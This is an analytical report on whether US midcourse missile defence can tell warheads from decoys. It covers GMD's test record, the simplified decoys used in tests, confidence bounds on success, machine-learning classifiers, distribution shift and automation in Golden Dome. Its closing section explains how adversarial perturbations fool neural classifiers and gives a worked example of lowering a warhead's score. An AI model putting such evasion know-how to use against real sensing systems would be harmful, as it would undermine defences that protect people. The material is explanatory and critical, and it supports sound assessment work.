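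Subrata Ghoshroy, the technical adviser on both reports, thought that GAO had been far too lenient. In late 2005 he accused it of suppressing evidence that the contractor had made false statements about the test's success and manipulated data. He also saw a conflict of interest in the earlier review, because two of the five reviewers worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop concepts used in TRW's software. GAO strongly denied suppressing evidence and offered other explanations for the discrepancies. Ghoshroy had seen far more of the record than most critics, so his account deserves some weight, but he did not have results from a completed independent run of the software either.

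### The inquiry at MIT

Postol also asked MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, to investigate the review for scientific fraud. An MIT professor conducted a preliminary inquiry in 2002. In his first draft he found no need for a full investigation, but after Postol objected he recommended one to resolve the remaining inconsistencies. The Missile Defense Agency refused MIT access to the classified documents, and the matter stalled until 2006, when the Pentagon appointed Godfrey, the director of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, to investigate.

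Godfrey interviewed nearly 50 people and reviewed more than 160 documents. He concluded that the Lincoln Laboratory scientists had not committed research misconduct, which under federal rules does not include honest errors or differences of opinion. MIT accepted his conclusion and closed the case, according to its *Letter and report on investigation into research misconduct*.

Officials and contractors had said that the flight demonstrated discrimination. He found that these statements "seem overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them, although his task did not include deciding whether the contractors had committed misconduct or whether the defence could discriminate. His finding carries particular weight because the Pentagon had chosen him, he had full access, and he cleared the scientists accused of fraud.

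### The check that nobody completed

An independent group could have tested the claim by starting with the sensor's raw signals, tracking the objects, generating its own reference data and running TRW's software on every usable second of data. No public record shows that anyone did this. Without that check, nobody outside the two companies could confirm that Boeing had processed the signals correctly, that TRW's reference data were sound, or that the warhead would have stayed first to the end.

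Nichols had planned to do the analysis. It had obtained the raw signals and had TRW's code running on its own computer. Its engineers told GAO that the analysis would take no more than two weeks once they had some missing information. Nichols said that it had dropped the work because its resources were limited.

No later flight tested the Boeing design, though one could have provided a different kind of evidence. In 1998 Boeing took charge of the whole programme and chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The third flight test, in October 1999, used Raytheon's vehicle and only two target objects instead of nine, so it could not test the review team's prediction about TRW's software. The Pentagon stopped funding the Boeing vehicle in mid-2000.

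## Decoys in intercept tests and in combat

GMD has tried to hit a mock warhead in space 20 times since October 1999. In most of those tests, the target missile was supposed to release at least one decoy, so the kill vehicle would have to distinguish the warhead from decoys. The tests are the best public evidence of whether it can, but their value depends on how closely the decoys resembled the warhead.

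### From nine objects to two

Officials originally planned to use nine objects in each of the first two intercept tests. The two competing sensors had observed the same set, made up of a mock warhead, replicas and balloons, in the fly-past tests of 1997 and 1998. The programme manager cut the set to the mock warhead and one large balloon. The final stage of the target missile would probably be in view too, although officials did not count it.

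According to GAO, the manager was responding to the Welch Panel, an independent group that had reviewed the flight tests of several missile defence programmes after a run of failures. The panel thought destroying a warhead by colliding with it was already hard enough. It wanted the programmes to show they could reliably hit simple targets before they added decoys, and it repeated this advice a month after the first intercept test. The director of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which later became the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the panel had wanted no decoys in the first tests. His organisation kept one so that the kill vehicle would have to do some discrimination.

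People inside the programme disagreed about the cut. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle would fly, wanted to keep all nine objects. It was confident of finding the warhead among them, and it thought keeping the same set was less risky because it would not have to revise its software. A senior official also objected because she wanted a more complete test of the system. Another official said the programme office was not concerned about discrimination at that time, since the countries it was defending against could develop only simple targets.

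Boeing and TRW recommended four objects: the mock warhead, the large balloon and two small balloons. They warned that adding decoys made it more likely that one would look different from the software's predictions. The medium balloons had been in storage for some time and had failed to deploy properly in other tests, and the replicas were the easiest to release wrongly.

The panel's advice was ordinary engineering caution, because a miss is easier to diagnose when fewer things can go wrong. The contractors' reason is more worrying, because an enemy's decoys would also differ from what the software expected. A half-inflated balloon is a mild version of a problem the system would face in a real attack. Postol alleged that the programme had cut the decoys to hide the sensor's weaknesses. GAO gives a more innocent explanation, and Raytheon's request for the full set counts somewhat against Postol's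 allegation, since a company that knew its sensor would fail had little reason to ask for more decoys.

### How different the decoys looked

*Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is the fullest public account of the decoys. In the first intercept test, the decoy balloon was 2.2 metres across. It appeared about six times as bright as the mock warhead to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor, and the missile's final stage appeared about three times as bright as the warhead. According to a Pentagon briefing, the kill vehicle detected only the balloon at first and correctly classified it from its appearance as not the warhead.

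The table summarises Wright's account of the 18 tests up to 2018. IFT stands for Integrated Flight Test, and FTG is the prefix the agency used for GMD tests from 2006.

| Test | Decoys | Brightness compared with the mock warhead | Warhead destroyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 (1999) | One large balloon | About six times as bright | Yes |
| IFT-4, IFT-5 (2000) | One large balloon | The same, but the balloon in IFT-5 did not inflate properly | No |
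| IFT-6, IFT-7 (2001) | One slightly smaller balloon | More than three times as bright | Yes |
| IFT-8, IFT-9 (2002) | One large balloon and two small ones | Large: about three times as bright. Small: a half to a third as bright | Yes |
| IFT-10, IFT-13C, IFT-14 (2002–2005) | Not relevant, because the interceptor failed early | – | No |
| FTG-02 (2006) | None | – | No, a glancing blow |
| FTG-03A (2007) | None | – | Yes |
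| FTG-05 (2008) | Planned, but did not deploy | – | Yes |
| FTG-06, FTG-06A, FTG-07 (2010–2013) | Planned | Not public | No |
| FTG-06B (2014) | Apparently two | Not public | Yes |
| FTG-15 (2017) | Apparently one | Much dimmer | Yes |

Every balloon in the 2002 tests was still much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, although the tests looked harder because they had three balloons instead of one. Wright does not mention any intercept test that used the replicas, the objects in the original set most like the warhead.

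Wright estimates the brightness figures mainly from the predictions in the Phase One Engineering Team's review of TRW's software. For the later balloons, he adjusts for size and assumes that the surface was similar. His conclusion would change only if these estimates were badly wrong. A picture from the kill vehicle's sensor in the July 2001 test also shows that the warhead was noticeably dimmer than the balloon and the final stage.

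The kill vehicle also received a description of each object before the flight. With a sixfold difference in brightness, the software could choose correctly even if that description was quite inaccurate, so a success is little evidence of how well it would work with poor reference data. The closest thing to a test of that happened by accident in July 2000, when the balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who then ran the programme, was being filmed for television when he heard the news, and said, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so nobody found out how serious the problem was.

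In August 2000 DOT&E made 50 recommendations about the test programme, and discrimination was one of its main concerns. GAO reported in 2004 that the agency had greatly expanded its research on discrimination. But the flight tests planned up to September 2007 would not address certain countermeasures that DOT&E considered simple for an enemy to use. The agency replied that it would make the targets more complex as it gradually proved that the system could discriminate.

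The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system hit a warhead accompanied by decoy balloons in October 2002 and did not do so again until 2014. In between, the Missile Defense Agency flew some tests without decoys, the decoys failed to deploy in another, and the interceptor failed in the rest.

### Eleven hits in 20 attempts

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in the 20 tests up to early 2025. The Pentagon counts one more because it includes the September 2006 test, in which the interceptor struck the target without destroying it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* quotes Michael Gilmore, a former head of DOT&E, who scored that test as "a hit, but not a kill". Gilmore's scoring seems right, because the interceptor's purpose is to destroy warheads.

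The causes Wright gives for the failures are faults such as a defective sensor or a kill vehicle that did not separate from its rocket. He attributes no failure to a kill vehicle choosing the wrong object. In nine of the 11 successes, the target included a decoy or some other countermeasure, and the kill vehicle chose correctly each time. GMD's discrimination record is therefore much better than its overall record, but the decoys that outsiders know anything about were easy to tell from the warhead.

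DOT&E also reported in 2015 that none of the tests from 2010 to 2014 had included complex countermeasures, which include penetration aids and target movements such as tumbling. It wrote that in the 2014 test the kill vehicle had picked out the lethal object from a "representative" ICBM target scene with countermeasures. But according to Wright, the Missile Defense Agency's report to Congress rated the test's discrimination difficulty as near the minimum.

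### What else made the tests easier

The arrangement of the objects in the tests was also artificial. In the July 2001 test, the target missile seems to have released the balloon and the warhead so that they were roughly in line with its final stage, as seen from the approaching kill vehicle. The kill vehicle's sensor has a narrow field of view, which Wright assumes is one degree wide, or about 9 km at 500 km. If the kill vehicle had approached from the side, it could not have seen all three objects at once during the last 70 seconds and would have had to keep turning between them. The alignment gave it more time to observe them all. Wright suspects that other tests used the same arrangement, but the Pentagon has not published the positions.

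The agency also made the mock warhead spin steadily in the 2017 test, so its brightness hardly varied. A warhead will probably tumble unless its builders deliberately stabilise it. A tumbling warhead would be harder to hit, and also harder to recognise for a classifier like Silberman's, which is designed on the assumption that a warhead looks steady. The programme originally planned tests against a tumbling warhead in 2001 and 2002. Wright says that none had taken place when he wrote, while the American Physical Society says only that the public does not know whether any have.

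According to the Society, the agency timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests had used targets with ICBM range, and none had involved an attack by several missiles at once. An attacker would choose the time of day, the number of missiles and the spacing of the objects, presumably to make the defence's job harder.

Some of these limits are hard to avoid. Safety rules prevent the agency from testing the system's operational sensors against targets that fly the paths North Korean missiles would take. Each test also costs $200 million to $300 million, and a failure is embarrassing. The agency says its tests discourage other countries from building missiles by showing that the United States can defeat them, so it has a reason to prefer tests it expects to pass.

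Simulations have to fill the gap, but according to the Society, GAO found in 2018 that the agency routinely used optimistic models of GMD's performance. The agency had also developed its own models of the threat, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated.

### The record up to December 2026

GMD's latest intercept test was on 11 December 2023. According to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*, the interceptor left its third stage unlit and released an upgraded kill vehicle early, which allows it to hit targets at closer range. The kill vehicle destroyed an intermediate-range missile, not an ICBM. The target carried countermeasures, but The War Zone could not find out what they were.

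Northrop Grumman, a contractor on the programme, called it GMD's "final slated flight test", and there is no public sign of another intercept attempt since. But the agency has continued to change the system. Collins (2026), the agency's director, told a House subcommittee in April that it had recently fielded discrimination improvements against "more complex threats with countermeasures". He also said that the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska had received new software a year early, improving its discrimination against additional threats. The agency does not seem to have tested either change in an intercept attempt.

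The main flight test of that radar, in June 2025, ended with a simulated intercept. Collins calls it a successful operational test, but DOT&E, which approved the test plan, did not observe the test, and its public report does not give a score for discrimination. The agency also used the test to try new classification software on the early-warning radar at Clear, also in Alaska. Collins describes this as "a huge success" and plans to install the software at the other early-warning radars. That is encouraging, since the National Research Council had thought these radars contributed almost nothing to choosing the target, but he doesn't say which objects the radar classified or how often it classified them correctly.

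DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, the latest detailed public assessment, lists five main challenges for missile defence, which it says are the same as the year before. The first is the need for realistic threats in flight and ground tests. The report finds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate particular new capabilities "rather than for operational realism". Tests and simulations have also covered too few kinds of countermeasures, too little jamming and too few attack sizes.

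The testers rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it did not provide enough resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace one important test ship and part of the money to replace a second. But it stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system in fiscal year 2024, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

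The agency now plans to test at least once a quarter. The first large tests for Golden Dome focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). These links matter for discrimination, but testing them doesn't show whether the sensors have identified the right object.

A harder test of discrimination may have to wait for new hardware. Collins expects an experimental flight of two of the Next Generation Interceptor's kill vehicles in 2028 and the first two flights of the complete interceptor in 2029. Two prototype satellites meant to distinguish lethal from non-lethal objects are due for launch the same year. Those dates could slip. Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020) describes an audit that found only 37 per cent of the agency's flight tests over the previous decade had taken place on schedule.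 GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon as a whole still struggles to deliver new technology on time.

### The agency's reply

The Missile Defense Agency argues that the tests have been realistic enough to prove the system's capability. It also says that safety and other constraints limit what the agency can do. Its spokesman called the two ICBM-range tests "operationally realistic". Breaking Defense also reports that the agency cited the confidence of senior commanders, including the general then responsible for defending North America.

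DOT&E gives the agency some support. It raised its rating of GMD after the first ICBM-range test, in May 2017. *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, its report for that fiscal year, gave GMD roughly the same endorsement against simple countermeasures that it has today. DOT&E has not extended that endorsement to harder targets.

The agency's director at the time, James Syring, went further and called the 2017 test "exactly the scenario we would expect to occur during an operational engagement". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* objects that the operators knew approximately when and where the target would be launched, what path it would follow and what it would look like. The target was also slower than an ICBM that could reach the continental United States. These are good reasons to doubt that the test matched an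 operational engagement exactly. Laura Grego, one of the analysts, added that a realistic test would probably have failed, but this is a guess because nobody has run one.

The Missile Defense Agency has also cited 92 successes in 112 attempts across all its programmes since 2001, or 82 per cent. Most of those tests involved systems built for shorter-range missiles, and some of those systems intercept inside the atmosphere. The figure is evidence that interceptors can now hit missiles fairly dependably, which was the Welch Panel's original concern, but it provides little evidence about whether they can choose the right object among decoys in space.

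### What a run of successes can prove

Even perfect results in realistic tests would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that the system's true probability of success is p, the same in every test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that all n tests succeed is then pⁿ. To find the lowest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians often look for the value of p at which that record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

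pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

This is called the 95 per cent lower confidence bound. The table also shows how long each number of tests would take at GMD's average pace of 20 tests in 25 years, and what it would cost at $200 million to $300 million per test.

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on success rate | Time at GMD's pace | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 4 years | $0.6–0.9 billion |
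| 10 | 74% | 12–13 years | $2–3 billion |
| 29 | 90% | 36 years | $6–9 billion |
| 59 | 95% | 74 years | $12–18 billion |

The agency's two successful tests against ICBM-range targets give a lower bound of 22 per cent. The nine successful tests with countermeasures give a lower bound of 72 per cent on the chance of choosing the right object, but only for targets like those in the tests. GMD's full record of 11 successes in 20 gives a lower bound of about 35 per cent for a single interceptor. The true rates could be much higher, since a small number of tests can't rule out either a good system or a mediocre one.

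Repeating a test does not always add an independent trial. The two tests in 2001 used the same objects, so the second gave useful evidence about the reliability of the hardware but little about discrimination, because software that recognises a certain balloon once will probably recognise it again.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests, but an opponent can adapt. Suppose there are ten ways to disguise a warhead, and the defence always sees through nine of them but never the tenth. If testers pick a disguise at random each time, the defence's average success rate is 90 per cent, and it has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row. An attacker who discovers the tenth disguise can use it every time and always get through.

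More random tests would eventually reveal that weakness, but having someone look for it deliberately is more efficient. This is the argument for the independent countermeasure designers that JASON recommended. Even if those designers found no disguise that works, one could still exist.

### What combat has shown

Combat is more realistic than GMD's tests because the enemy chooses the missiles, the timing and any decoys. But no country has fired an ICBM at the United States, so all the combat evidence comes from shorter-range missiles and other defensive systems.

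In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's modified Scud missiles tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere. The pieces acted as accidental decoys against the American Patriot system, and the damaged missiles also moved erratically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*, the Pentagon at first gave glowing reports of Patriot's performance, but GAO later found that only 9 per cent of the intercept attempts were reliably successful. That figure does not isolate the effect of the debris, because Patriot could have missed for other reasons. The difference between the two assessments is still a good reason to be cautious about early official accounts of success.

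Russia has used purpose-built decoys in Ukraine. In March 2022 The New York Times reported, citing a US intelligence official, that Iskander-M missiles were releasing small devices that emit radio signals and heat to mislead air defences. This shows that a modern army considers decoys worth carrying even on a short-range missile with a conventional warhead, but not how well they work. Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian missiles, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, says it does not have access to the US Army's data on Patriot's performance, so it cannot use that experience properly.

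The largest body of evidence comes from Iran's attacks since 2024. According to Collins, Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, along with drones and cruise missiles, on 13 April 2024, and more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October. Iran attacked again during the 12-day war of June 2025 and in March 2026. American, Israeli and allied forces responded with several kinds of interceptor, including hundreds from THAAD, a US Army system that can intercept missiles just inside or outside the atmosphere.

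Collins says that the network performed "exactly as intended" in 2026. DOT&E is more restrained but broadly positive, saying that THAAD demonstrated capability against Iranian missiles in 2025 and that Patriot showed "some capability" against a salvo aimed at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. Lamb, writing with Grego, estimates that the defenders, who had advance warning and time to prepare, intercepted 70 to 80 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles in 2024. That is a substantial success against conventional warheads, but at the same rate two or three out of ten nuclear-armed missiles would get through.

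These battles are good evidence that sensors and interceptors can work together under pressure and handle many missiles at once, which GMD's tests have never shown. They are much weaker evidence about decoys. Neither Collins nor DOT&E says publicly whether Iran used any, or how often a defender fired at the wrong object. Where a warhead had separated from its rocket, the defence had to tell the two apart, but that is one of the easier forms of discrimination. Air resistance also makes discrimination easier for interceptors that work within the atmosphere.

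The defenders also had time to learn between attacks. The agency used combat observations to write new software for THAAD, and sent 15 rapid updates to Navy ships after the fighting in the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. DOT&E reports that the same analysis identified features that the agency should add to its tests. Analysing combat observations is probably the best way to correct reference data, because it uses measurements of the enemy's real missiles. GMD would have to identify North Korea's warheads without any earlier combat to learn from.

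## Where machine learning is used or planned

One US early-warning radar has run classification software that uses machine learning, and the Missile Defense Agency wants to install the software at the other early-warning radars. Most other public examples are research projects, prototypes or plans. Officials tend to call all of these systems "AI", whether they label objects, filter out clutter or assign weapons.

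| Work | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Object Classification | Classify midcourse objects with early-warning radars | Tested at one radar, with a contract for wider deployment under way in April |
| Clutter research for missile defence radars | Reduce the effect of harmless objects and signals | Funded research, begun by 2020 |
| Air Force infrared project | Prepare machine learning for data from new warning and tracking satellites | Funded |
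| Discriminating Space Sensor | Tell lethal objects from harmless ones from orbit | Two prototypes due in 2029, role of machine learning unclear |
| Golden Dome command and control | Combine sensor data and assign weapons | In development, first large tests held |
| Space-based interceptors | Destroy missiles from orbit, with help from AI | Companies building prototypes |

### New software for old radars

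The agency tried the radar software, Advanced Object Classification, at Clear, Alaska, during the June 2025 test of the Long Range Discrimination Radar. It later asked companies how they could improve the software, in a notice reproduced on the tender-listing site BidNet Direct. The software contains 37 algorithms meant to classify midcourse objects more accurately when an attacker uses countermeasures. According to the notice, machine learning improves the overall result, but the agency did not say which method it used or how many of the algorithms use machine learning.

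It isn't quite clear whether the software is already in service. The notice, a request for help with version 1.1, mentions "testing and fielding" version 1.0. Six months later, Collins told Congress that the agency was awarding a contract to expand the software and deploy it to every early-warning radar site. Version 1.0 is most likely running only at Clear.

DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that the upgrade needs no change to the radar's hardware, the pulses it sends or the format of its messages to GMD's fire control system. That should make it cheap and quick to install, but it also limits what the software can achieve. The radar will receive the same echoes as before, which are too coarse to show an object's length, although machine learning may find useful patterns in how they vary over time. Collins's "huge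 success" could therefore be a large improvement on a very low starting point. The unchanged message format may also be a limitation, because the classifier can report its uncertainty about an object to fire control only if the existing messages have room for that information.

For version 1.1, the agency wants to store the classification data in a simple file that it can change without recompiling the software or going back to the developer. The agency could then update outdated reference data quickly when a new threat appears, but it could also change how the classifier behaves without an assessment by the people who wrote it. As with TRW's revised model in 1997, nobody would know how well such a change worked on a new target until someone tested it.

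### Clutter, satellites and a new space sensor

Some of the funded work aims to reduce radar clutter, the harmless objects and signals that powerful radars also pick up. This is an easier problem than finding a warhead among decoys. Engineers can collect real clutter whenever a radar is switched on, which they cannot do with enemy decoys. The agency awarded a company called TSC about $1.5 million to reduce the effect of clutter with machine learning, according to Inknowvation, which lists small-business research awards. TSC had first tried its algorithms on a stand-in problem. It then planned to adapt them to specific radars and check them against measured data and better simulations.

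For satellite warning, a contract record on G2Xchange shows the Air Force paying to "accelerate" machine learning for infrared data from the planned large constellation of warning and tracking satellites. The record doesn't show how well the machine learning performs. Warning satellites regularly observe real rocket launches and fires, so engineers have plenty of examples of both. But much of the older data comes from satellites 36,000 km up, and a network trained on it may do worse on images from low orbit, where the background moves quickly across the view. Engineers also have to simulate a large nuclear attack, the most important event for the system to recognise, because no satellite has recorded one.

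The Discriminating Space Sensor is at an earlier stage. Frontier India reported that the concept had passed ground tests by April 2024. Collins said at a 2025 hearing that the Missile Defense Agency will build the prototypes and the Space Force will turn them into an operational system (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon to Deploy Discriminating Space Sensor for Ballistic Threat*). He told Congress in 2026 that the sensor should follow missiles and their payloads from "birth to death", but he did not describe how its software would tell the objects apart. The sensor may well use machine learning, though the announced plans do not confirm this.

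The agency may also be short of people who can judge such software. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026, Collins said he had set up teams to look for gaps in the agency's expertise. He named artificial intelligence and machine learning among the areas where the agency probably still needed to grow.

### Training on one set of objects and meeting another

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers use to build a classifier and the data it receives in use. It can arise because a simulator gets the physics wrong, so that a simulated cone and a real cone of the same design produce different echoes. It can also arise because the enemy builds a decoy unlike anything the engineers thought to simulate.

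Flight tests can reveal errors in the physics of the models, as they did when the Army Science Board panel compared the models with infrared measurements. They are much less useful for anticipating unfamiliar decoys, because the targets in US tests are American guesses about what an enemy would build. A classifier that passes a test on real measurements could therefore still fail in an attack.

The published research on neural networks mostly leaves both problems unresolved. Both studies of ballistic targets described earlier used simulated echoes, and Jung and colleagues tested their network only on the six kinds of object in its training data. Researchers could learn more from their existing simulations by leaving one kind of object out of the training data and then checking which label the network gives it.

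Total variation distance, the measure used earlier to compare warheads with decoys, can also compare a simulator with reality. Let P be the distribution of simulated objects together with their correct labels, and Q the same distribution for a real attack. Let E be the set of cases that the network gets wrong. The two distributions cannot differ by more than TV on any set, so

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

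If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of simulated examples and the total variation distance (TV) between simulated and real data is 0.3, its error rate in a real attack could be as high as 31 per cent. It could also be much lower, because the differences may not affect the features that the network uses. With 10,000 independent test examples, engineers can measure a 1 per cent error rate on simulated data to within about 0.2 percentage points. But they can't measure TV without a sample of real attacks, and simulating another million examples doesn't reduce it.

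The damage depends on what the attacker changes, as this example shows. Suppose engineers train a classifier on simulated warheads and decoys whose readings follow bell curves, with averages of 0 for warheads and 4 for decoys and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Training puts the boundary at 2. The table assumes equal numbers of warheads and decoys.

| Real objects | Warheads missed | Decoys called warheads | Overall error | Overall error after retraining |
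|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Decoys average 2.5 instead of 4 | 2.3% | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Warheads average 3 instead of 0 | 84% | 2.3% | 43% | 31% |

The last row is a simple case of anti-simulation, and the classifier misses most of the warheads. If the engineers had examples of the new objects, they could retrain the classifier and recover part of the lost performance. They could not recover the rest with better training data, because the warheads and decoys have become more alike.

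A classifier may be highly confident even when something is wrong. The likelihood ratio for an object with reading x is e^(4(2 − x)) with the simulated averages of 0 and 4. A reading of −6 is at least six standard deviations from the centre of either class, so the object resembles nothing in the training data. Yet the ratio is e³², or about 80 trillion to one in favour of a warhead. A neural network can be just as confident about an unfamiliar object, because training adjusts it only to separate the classes in its examples.

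Even if every object looks exactly as the engineers simulated it, the ratio of decoys to warheads may differ from that in the training data. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of each correctly gives an object a 90 per cent chance of being a warhead, or odds of nine to one. If the real threat cloud contains 20 decoys for each warhead, the odds fall to nine to 20, or a probability of about 31 per cent. The defence can easily correct for this if it knows the ratio, but the attacker chooses how many decoys to send.

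### Getting better examples

Combat is one source of real examples. Collins told the Senate hearing that during the recent fighting in the Middle East, analysts collected data from every weapon system each day, and that operators changed their tactics within a day of an adversary changing its own. Frontier India reports that two US tracking satellites launched in 2024 have also observed the fighting in the Middle East and Eastern Europe. These observations should help against the missiles that Iran and Russia have fired, but less against a North Korean ICBM.

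The Discriminating Space Sensor could help if it observes foreign missile tests from launch to re-entry, since each test would provide measurements of objects that the adversary actually built. This may be one of its most valuable uses. But a state that knew about the sensor could keep its best decoys out of its tests. It might also test anti-simulation balloons only on the ground, which the American Physical Society argues would be adequate, and the sensor would then have no balloon tests to observe.

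Simulation will remain important however much data arrives. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a contract to modernise the Missile Defense Agency's virtual test environment and move it to the cloud. The environment is used to test the missile defence system rather than to train classifiers, but errors in the simulated threats would affect both. Because Lockheed Martin is also building the Next Generation Interceptor, it is more important that someone outside the company checks the threat models. The reviewers of TRW's software never checked its simulations in this way.

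### Golden Dome and automatic decisions

Golden Dome's leaders want AI to help plan interceptions and choose weapons, as well as label objects. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, told the Senate hearing that AI would interpret more data and so produce "a better fire control solution", meaning a better calculation of where and when to intercept a target. Collins has described "embedding" machine learning across the network of sensors, command posts and weapons, mainly to decide which weapons to use during a large attack. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, says that existing defences, new tracking satellites and advanced interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". It has signed agreements with 12 companies to develop interceptors that would be based in orbit.

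These statements describe aims and contain very little about how well the software can identify a target. In his written testimony, Guetlein (2026) listed decoys and penetration aids among the countermeasures that adversaries are adding, but wrote that the technology for Golden Dome already exists and that the challenge is mainly organisational. That may be true of connecting systems that already work, but it is hard to reconcile with the public record on midcourse discrimination, where JASON, the National Research Council and the American Physical Society all found serious technical problems.

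On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with a person approving each action, and can move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support Golden Dome and work in the industry that would build it, quote the speech in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. They agree with him that people could not make every decision in time. A large attack could produce thousands of tracks, and an interceptor in orbit can reach a missile in its boost phase only if it is close enough to arrive before the engines burn out.

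Rough arithmetic supports them. Ten operators sharing 1,000 tracks and spending five seconds on each would need 500 seconds, but North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. The argument is weaker for midcourse defence against a few missiles, where the threat cloud coasts for 20 to 30 minutes and people could review the most important choices. Even then, operators can't tell a decoy from a warhead if the two look the same to every sensor. They are more likely to notice that the whole picture makes no sense, for example because a sensor has failed or the supposed attack does not fit the political situation.

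Gopalaswamy and Dant compare Guetlein's description to a slider and ask who moves it. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then begin on its own, and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens when a track could be either a launch or debris, or when an adversary has learned what moves the slider. These questions concern authority as well as engineering, and a more accurate classifier would not settle them.

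For classification, the most serious question seems to be how an adversary could exploit the system. Suppose the system becomes more automatic as the number of apparent threats rises. An attacker could release cheap objects to raise that number, then exploit a weakness in the classifier that an operator might have caught. Or it could try to make the attack look small, so that the software kept waiting for human approval. If the same classifier labels the objects and counts the threats, one mistake could misrepresent the attack and exclude the operator who might have questioned it. This would not require an attack on the neural network itself, which is a separate danger.

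Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's civil defence warnings as a model for Golden Dome. In Israel, a radar detection can set off a public alarm within seconds, with no person in the chain, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Writing the rules early is sensible, but automation would be riskier in Golden Dome for two reasons. A false alarm in Israel sends people to shelters for a while, whereas one in Golden Dome could use up interceptors or even destroy a harmless rocket. Golden Dome's designers also won't have thousands of real ICBM attacks to practise on, so they will have to write and rehearse most of its rules in simulation, with the risks of distribution shift. Automatic interception is separate from any decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

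After the first two large Golden Dome tests, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said he wanted later tests to be larger and to find "where failure is", DefenseScoop reported. Looking for failures is the right aim, but he did not say whether testers would use deception to test the classifiers or the rules for automation. The later tests also depend on money that Congress may not provide.

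Guetlein plans to finish the first stage by 2028 using mainly existing equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Prototypes of the Discriminating Space Sensor are not due in orbit until 2029, so any automation in the first stage will have to work without them.

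## Adversarial examples against radar and infrared classifiers

A neural network can label one input correctly and mislabel another that is almost identical. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause such a mistake. In some computer experiments on radar data, these altered inputs fool the classifier nearly every time. It is much less clear whether an attacker could do the same to a missile defence.

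### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that a classifier f receives measurements x of an object whose true label is y. Its loss, L, is a number that grows as its answer gets further from the true label. Training adjusts the network to make the loss small. An attack leaves the network alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every measurement i.

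The limit ε is the most that any single measurement may change. Some researchers instead limit the total size of the change, or the number of measurements it affects. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "debris" for a warhead, can minimise the loss for that label.

A simple linear score shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of 100 radar samples by a weight and adds up the results:

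s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

A positive score means "warhead". The attacker may change each sample by up to 0.01, so it lowers the samples that have positive weights and raises those that have negative ones. Every change then pushes the score down, by a total of

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀|).

If the weights have an average size of 1, changing each of the 100 samples by only 0.01 can lower the score by 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1. An object with a score of 0.8 would then drop to −0.2 and be classified as "harmless".

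Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because most of it cancels out. If every weight has a size of 1 and noise randomly raises or lowers each of 100 samples by 0.01, the score typically moves by only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. With n samples, the deliberate change moves the score √n times as far as random noise typically does, which is a factor of 128 for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. A classifier can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still be easy to fool deliberately.

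A kill vehicle that picks the object with the highest score gives the attacker another advantage. The attacker builds both the warhead and the decoys, so it can lower the warhead's score by 1 and raise a decoy's by 1, which narrows the gap between them by 2.

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to pictures could make neural networks misclassify them. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the networks' linearity. Networks often behave much like linear functions over small changes to their input, although they are not linear overall. Peng, Peng and colleagues mention other explanations in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), and researchers have not settled on one.

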